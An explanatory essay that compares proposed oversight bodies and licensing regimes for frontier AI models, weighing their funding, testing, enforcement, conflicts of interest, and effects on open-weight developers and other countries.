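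Access to the best models gives countries a reason to join, which most voluntary bodies lack. A government that wants those models for its hospitals or cyber defences might accept inspections and common rules in return, without first negotiating a treaty.

But the same reward does little to discipline OpenAI. Losing access to frontier models hurts a country or company that buys them, not a developer that has just built one. Axios also describes market access as part of the leverage, and losing that could hurt a developer if governments passed laws to keep its model out. The reward also creates a new conflict of interest, because a government that gets OpenAI's models through the forum has something to lose by voting that OpenAI has broken the rules.

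Whether China would belong is unclear. In May, Lehane told reporters that countries "including China" could take part in a global body, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). But after the G7 lunch, he referred to a forum for "the different democratic countries", as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports. No government has set up the forum yet.

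The other international plan, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", comes from governments. The Dutch government published it on 22 September, signed by leaders and ministers of 21 countries (20 in other accounts) and the European Commission. It asks for compulsory testing before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN member states to consider a new international body to set standards and check compliance.

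Few of the signatories have a leading developer to protect, which makes their plan more credible than one written by a company but also limits what they can do by themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign. The new body's inspectors would need permission from the US or Chinese government to enter most of the leading laboratories.

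So far governments have only been asked to consider the idea. Britain may promote it through its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" and will outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida this December. He hopes leaders will ratify an agreement in Manchester in November 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The same page describes ten non-binding principles that AI companies helped to draft and King Charles launched on 4 December. Under these principles, red lines on matters such as bioweapons should require international agreement.

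### Licensed evaluators

Several American legislatures prefer to license many evaluators instead of creating one large body. These evaluators, called *independent verification organisations*, are private bodies with a government licence to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues have traced the laws and bills that take this approach.

California's new law, SB 813, is voluntary for developers. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want this status must get it by 2028. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five evaluators, and Virginia is studying whether the idea would work.

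The federal FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would go much further. It would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal that autumn. A separate discussion draft from June would have made CAISI the main licensing authority.

Licensing could offset evaluators' incentive to please their clients, because an evaluator could lose its licence for a careless report. Evaluators can specialise in different areas, and the government doesn't have to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in this argument, since some of them belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, but readers can judge it without having to trust them.

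Two problems could weaken these laws. First, if a developer may choose among the licensed evaluators, it can look for the most lenient one. Second, if assessments happen every six months regardless of when models are released, a model could be released and become obsolete between two assessments. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI endorsed both California bills in September. Lehane wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, and that it had changed its mind about some state bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI could easily support SB 813 because the law doesn't require it to do anything.

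### The proposals side by side

"Open" in this table means that the published plans and the press reports about them don't settle the point.

| | Hassabis's body | SAFA (mostly unnamed sources) | Amodei's agency | Altman's forum | Governments' Call | Licensed evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | Federal version stalled | No public launch or charter | Proposal | Proposal | Request to consider a body | California law passed; FRONTIER AI Act a bill |
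| Who funds it? | Mostly industry | Open | Presumably taxpayers | Open | Open | Often the developer under assessment |
| Who sits on the board? | Independent majority, according to an interview | Open; some names discussed | Government officials; no seats for developers | Governments, independent experts and others | Presumably governments | Each evaluator has its own |
| Who tests? | The body, with federal agencies | Outside testers; SAFA's own role undecided | An agency or authorised private testers | Open | Qualified outside experts | Licensed private organisations |
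| Who decides that a model failed? | Presumably the body; procedure open | Open | The government, using outside tests | Open | Open | The evaluator, against set requirements |
| Is the finding public? | Open | Open | Summaries and an evaluator's review | Open | Open for tests; governments share incident reports | Depends on the law and the contract |
| What penalty follows? | None at first, later no US deployment | Open | Blocked release, fines based on revenue | Loss of access to models and markets | Open | None in California for skipping an assessment |
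| What about non-members and Chinese developers? | Could cover every frontier model; no method for compelling foreign labs | Meta and many open-model developers outside the first round; China open | No membership; size thresholds decide | Outsiders lose access; China might join | China and the US didn't sign | California leaves it to the developer; the federal bill covers large ones |

### A failed test a week before release

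Suppose a company that helped found one of these bodies plans to release a model on 30 March. On 23 March, testers report that the model can break into a well-defended network without human help, which the body's standard forbids. The company replies that the result is meaningless because the testers switched off safeguards that no customer could switch off. It might be right, since a safeguard that customers can't remove does reduce the risk, unless somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the weights.

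**Under Hassabis's plan**, the company can release the model on 30 March as scheduled if the body is still at the stage where review is voluntary. Hassabis expects labs to work with the body on critical weaknesses that emerge after release, so the company could present an early launch and a later repair as cooperation. The essay doesn't say whether the body could tell the public about the failed test.

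Once a pass is compulsory, the company can't deploy the model in the United States until it has one. Each week of argument costs the company money, so it has a reason to settle the dispute quickly or fix the model. But the essay gives no deadline and no procedure for a second test or an appeal. If the first test took 23 days and a repeat took as long, the model would be 16 days late even if the company was right. The requirement covers only the US market, so the company might still launch in Europe on 30 March and keep using the model internally.

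**SAFA** has no published charter, so every question about its rules is open, including whether the founders would vote on the result. If only the three founders voted, the accused company would vote no, so a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and consensus minus one would all require both of the other founders to vote against it. Under full consensus, no vote against the company could succeed.

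Both would be judging a competitor shortly before their own models faced the same test, and they might worry that stopping its launch would look like a group boycott. An independent panel would be a much better judge. The founders could write one into the charter now, before any of them knows whose model will fail first, and require a short, fixed delay to the release while the panel decides.

Under Amodei's plan, the evaluator reports its result and the government decides whether the risk is unacceptable. The company being evaluated can't rely on being a member, and its competitors have no say. It can present its argument about safeguards to officials who have no competing product.

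What happens on 30 March is less certain. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, which may mean that a model can go on sale unless the government acts. In that case delay would favour the company, and the agency would have only a week to judge a technical dispute. If the model needed permission first, as a new type of aircraft does, delay would keep it off the market. Amodei asks in his essay for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which would matter a good deal to a company that had recently displeased the White House, but he does not describe it. Anthropic's summary leaves those safeguards to the full text of the framework.

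### Meta's and Nvidia's opposition

Zuckerberg and Huang have opposed the plans most effectively so far, if The Information's sources are right that the two helped stall the executive order. Huang argues that each company is responsible for deploying its models safely, and that a coordinated pause isn't the answer. He has also called other executives' warnings about catastrophe "irresponsible" and not grounded in science. Zuckerberg takes a similar view.

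Nvidia and Meta both have money at stake. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Meta is trying to catch up with the companies that would write the rules. Their argument still deserves an answer, because a company that knows it alone will take the blame may be more careful than one that can point to a certificate from a standards body.

This works best for harms that a court can remedy afterwards, and badly for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because no company could pay for the damage. Huang seems to accept part of this. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that if the labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Someone other than the labs would have to decide that they had failed.

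The objection is harder to answer when it is limited to coordinated slowdowns. Hassabis wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. With federal oversight, that might survive an antitrust challenge, but under SAFA it would be a private agreement among competitors.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said AI does need guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports, so it doesn't object to every shared commitment. Axios points out that, unlike start-ups, the largest companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through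 a complicated certification process.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, compares Amodei's plan to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheap generics. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. A 30-day review would use up about a quarter of that lead if open-weight rivals were exempt, so the leading labs plausibly have a commercial motive for wanting the rules to cover everyone. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who raises the conflict of interest in the same article, still thinks many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held".

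The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to a few large companies. How well this works depends on the threshold. Anthropic's is based partly on AI revenue and research spending, so a developer that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research would be exempt even if its model was as dangerous as Anthropic's. Hassabis's is based on what the model can do, which is better for safety but could cover a small company that had built a very capable model cheaply and couldn't afford a long dispute. The body could solve this by testing small developers' models for free, since larger companies would pay for most of its work anyway.

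Open-weight models need review before release more than closed models do, because nobody can recall them afterwards. This justifies testing them, but it doesn't justify letting competitors with closed models decide what counts as a pass. If SAFA leaves most open-model developers out of its first round and later applies its benchmarks to them, those developers will face rules they had no part in writing.

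### American control over access

When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, the European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call — this is the reckoning* (2026) called for an emergency summit on Europe's technological independence. Although the Forum is an industry group that would presumably like governments to spend more on European AI, it was responding to an actual loss of access.

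TechCentral makes the same complaint from South Africa. Under Hassabis's plan, a body in Washington would in effect decide which models reach African markets, and no African government would have a say. The plan would also leave the US government with the power to impose export controls, so a president could still block a model that had passed every test. Altman's forum would at least give other governments a seat, but their access would depend on following the rules.

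Supporters can reply that Washington already has this power because most of the companies are American, and that a known test and timetable would be better for a European hospital than a sudden order. Both points are true, and a known test and timetable are probably the most that other countries can get in the near future. Ojha reports in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei wants democracies to coordinate on chips, export controls and safety standards. That would give America's allies some influence but leave out most of the world.

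The UN-linked body would properly address the complaint if the United States agreed to join it. Until then, a useful compromise would be to let foreign governments' institutes take part in the tests and see the full results, so they could judge for themselves whether an American decision was about safety. China is a harder problem for all these plans. An American body can keep a Chinese model off the US market, but it can't make a Chinese developer submit one for testing, and it can't stop people elsewhere from downloading the weights.

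### Civil society seats and enforcement

As reported, SAFA would meet neither of Brookings's two conditions, which are civil society participation and enforceable standards. Hassabis's body would meet the second once passing became compulsory. Its board would include experts and open-source developers, but he reserves no seats for consumers, workers or other members of the public. Amodei's agency would have enforceable standards and would represent the public in a different way, by answering to elected politicians.

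Companies might object that outsiders without technical training would slow the work down. That is a fair worry about designing a cyberattack test, but it is less convincing about deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product, since engineers have no special authority on that question.

Seats alone may not achieve much, though, if the people who hold them can't spend as much time on the work as the paid staff of large companies. Brookings doesn't say how many seats it wants, who would pay for them or whether they would carry a vote. The right to demand that the body test a particular model and the right to publish a dissent when it decides not to act are modest powers, but they might be worth more than an extra vote.

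Brookings would also broaden the scope to cover standards for how companies treat competitors and customers, including whether app developers can get computing power and connect to the models. These concerns are real, but asking the same body to settle them would give its members many more commercial interests to fight over. Competition authorities already do that work, without also having to test a model in 30 days.
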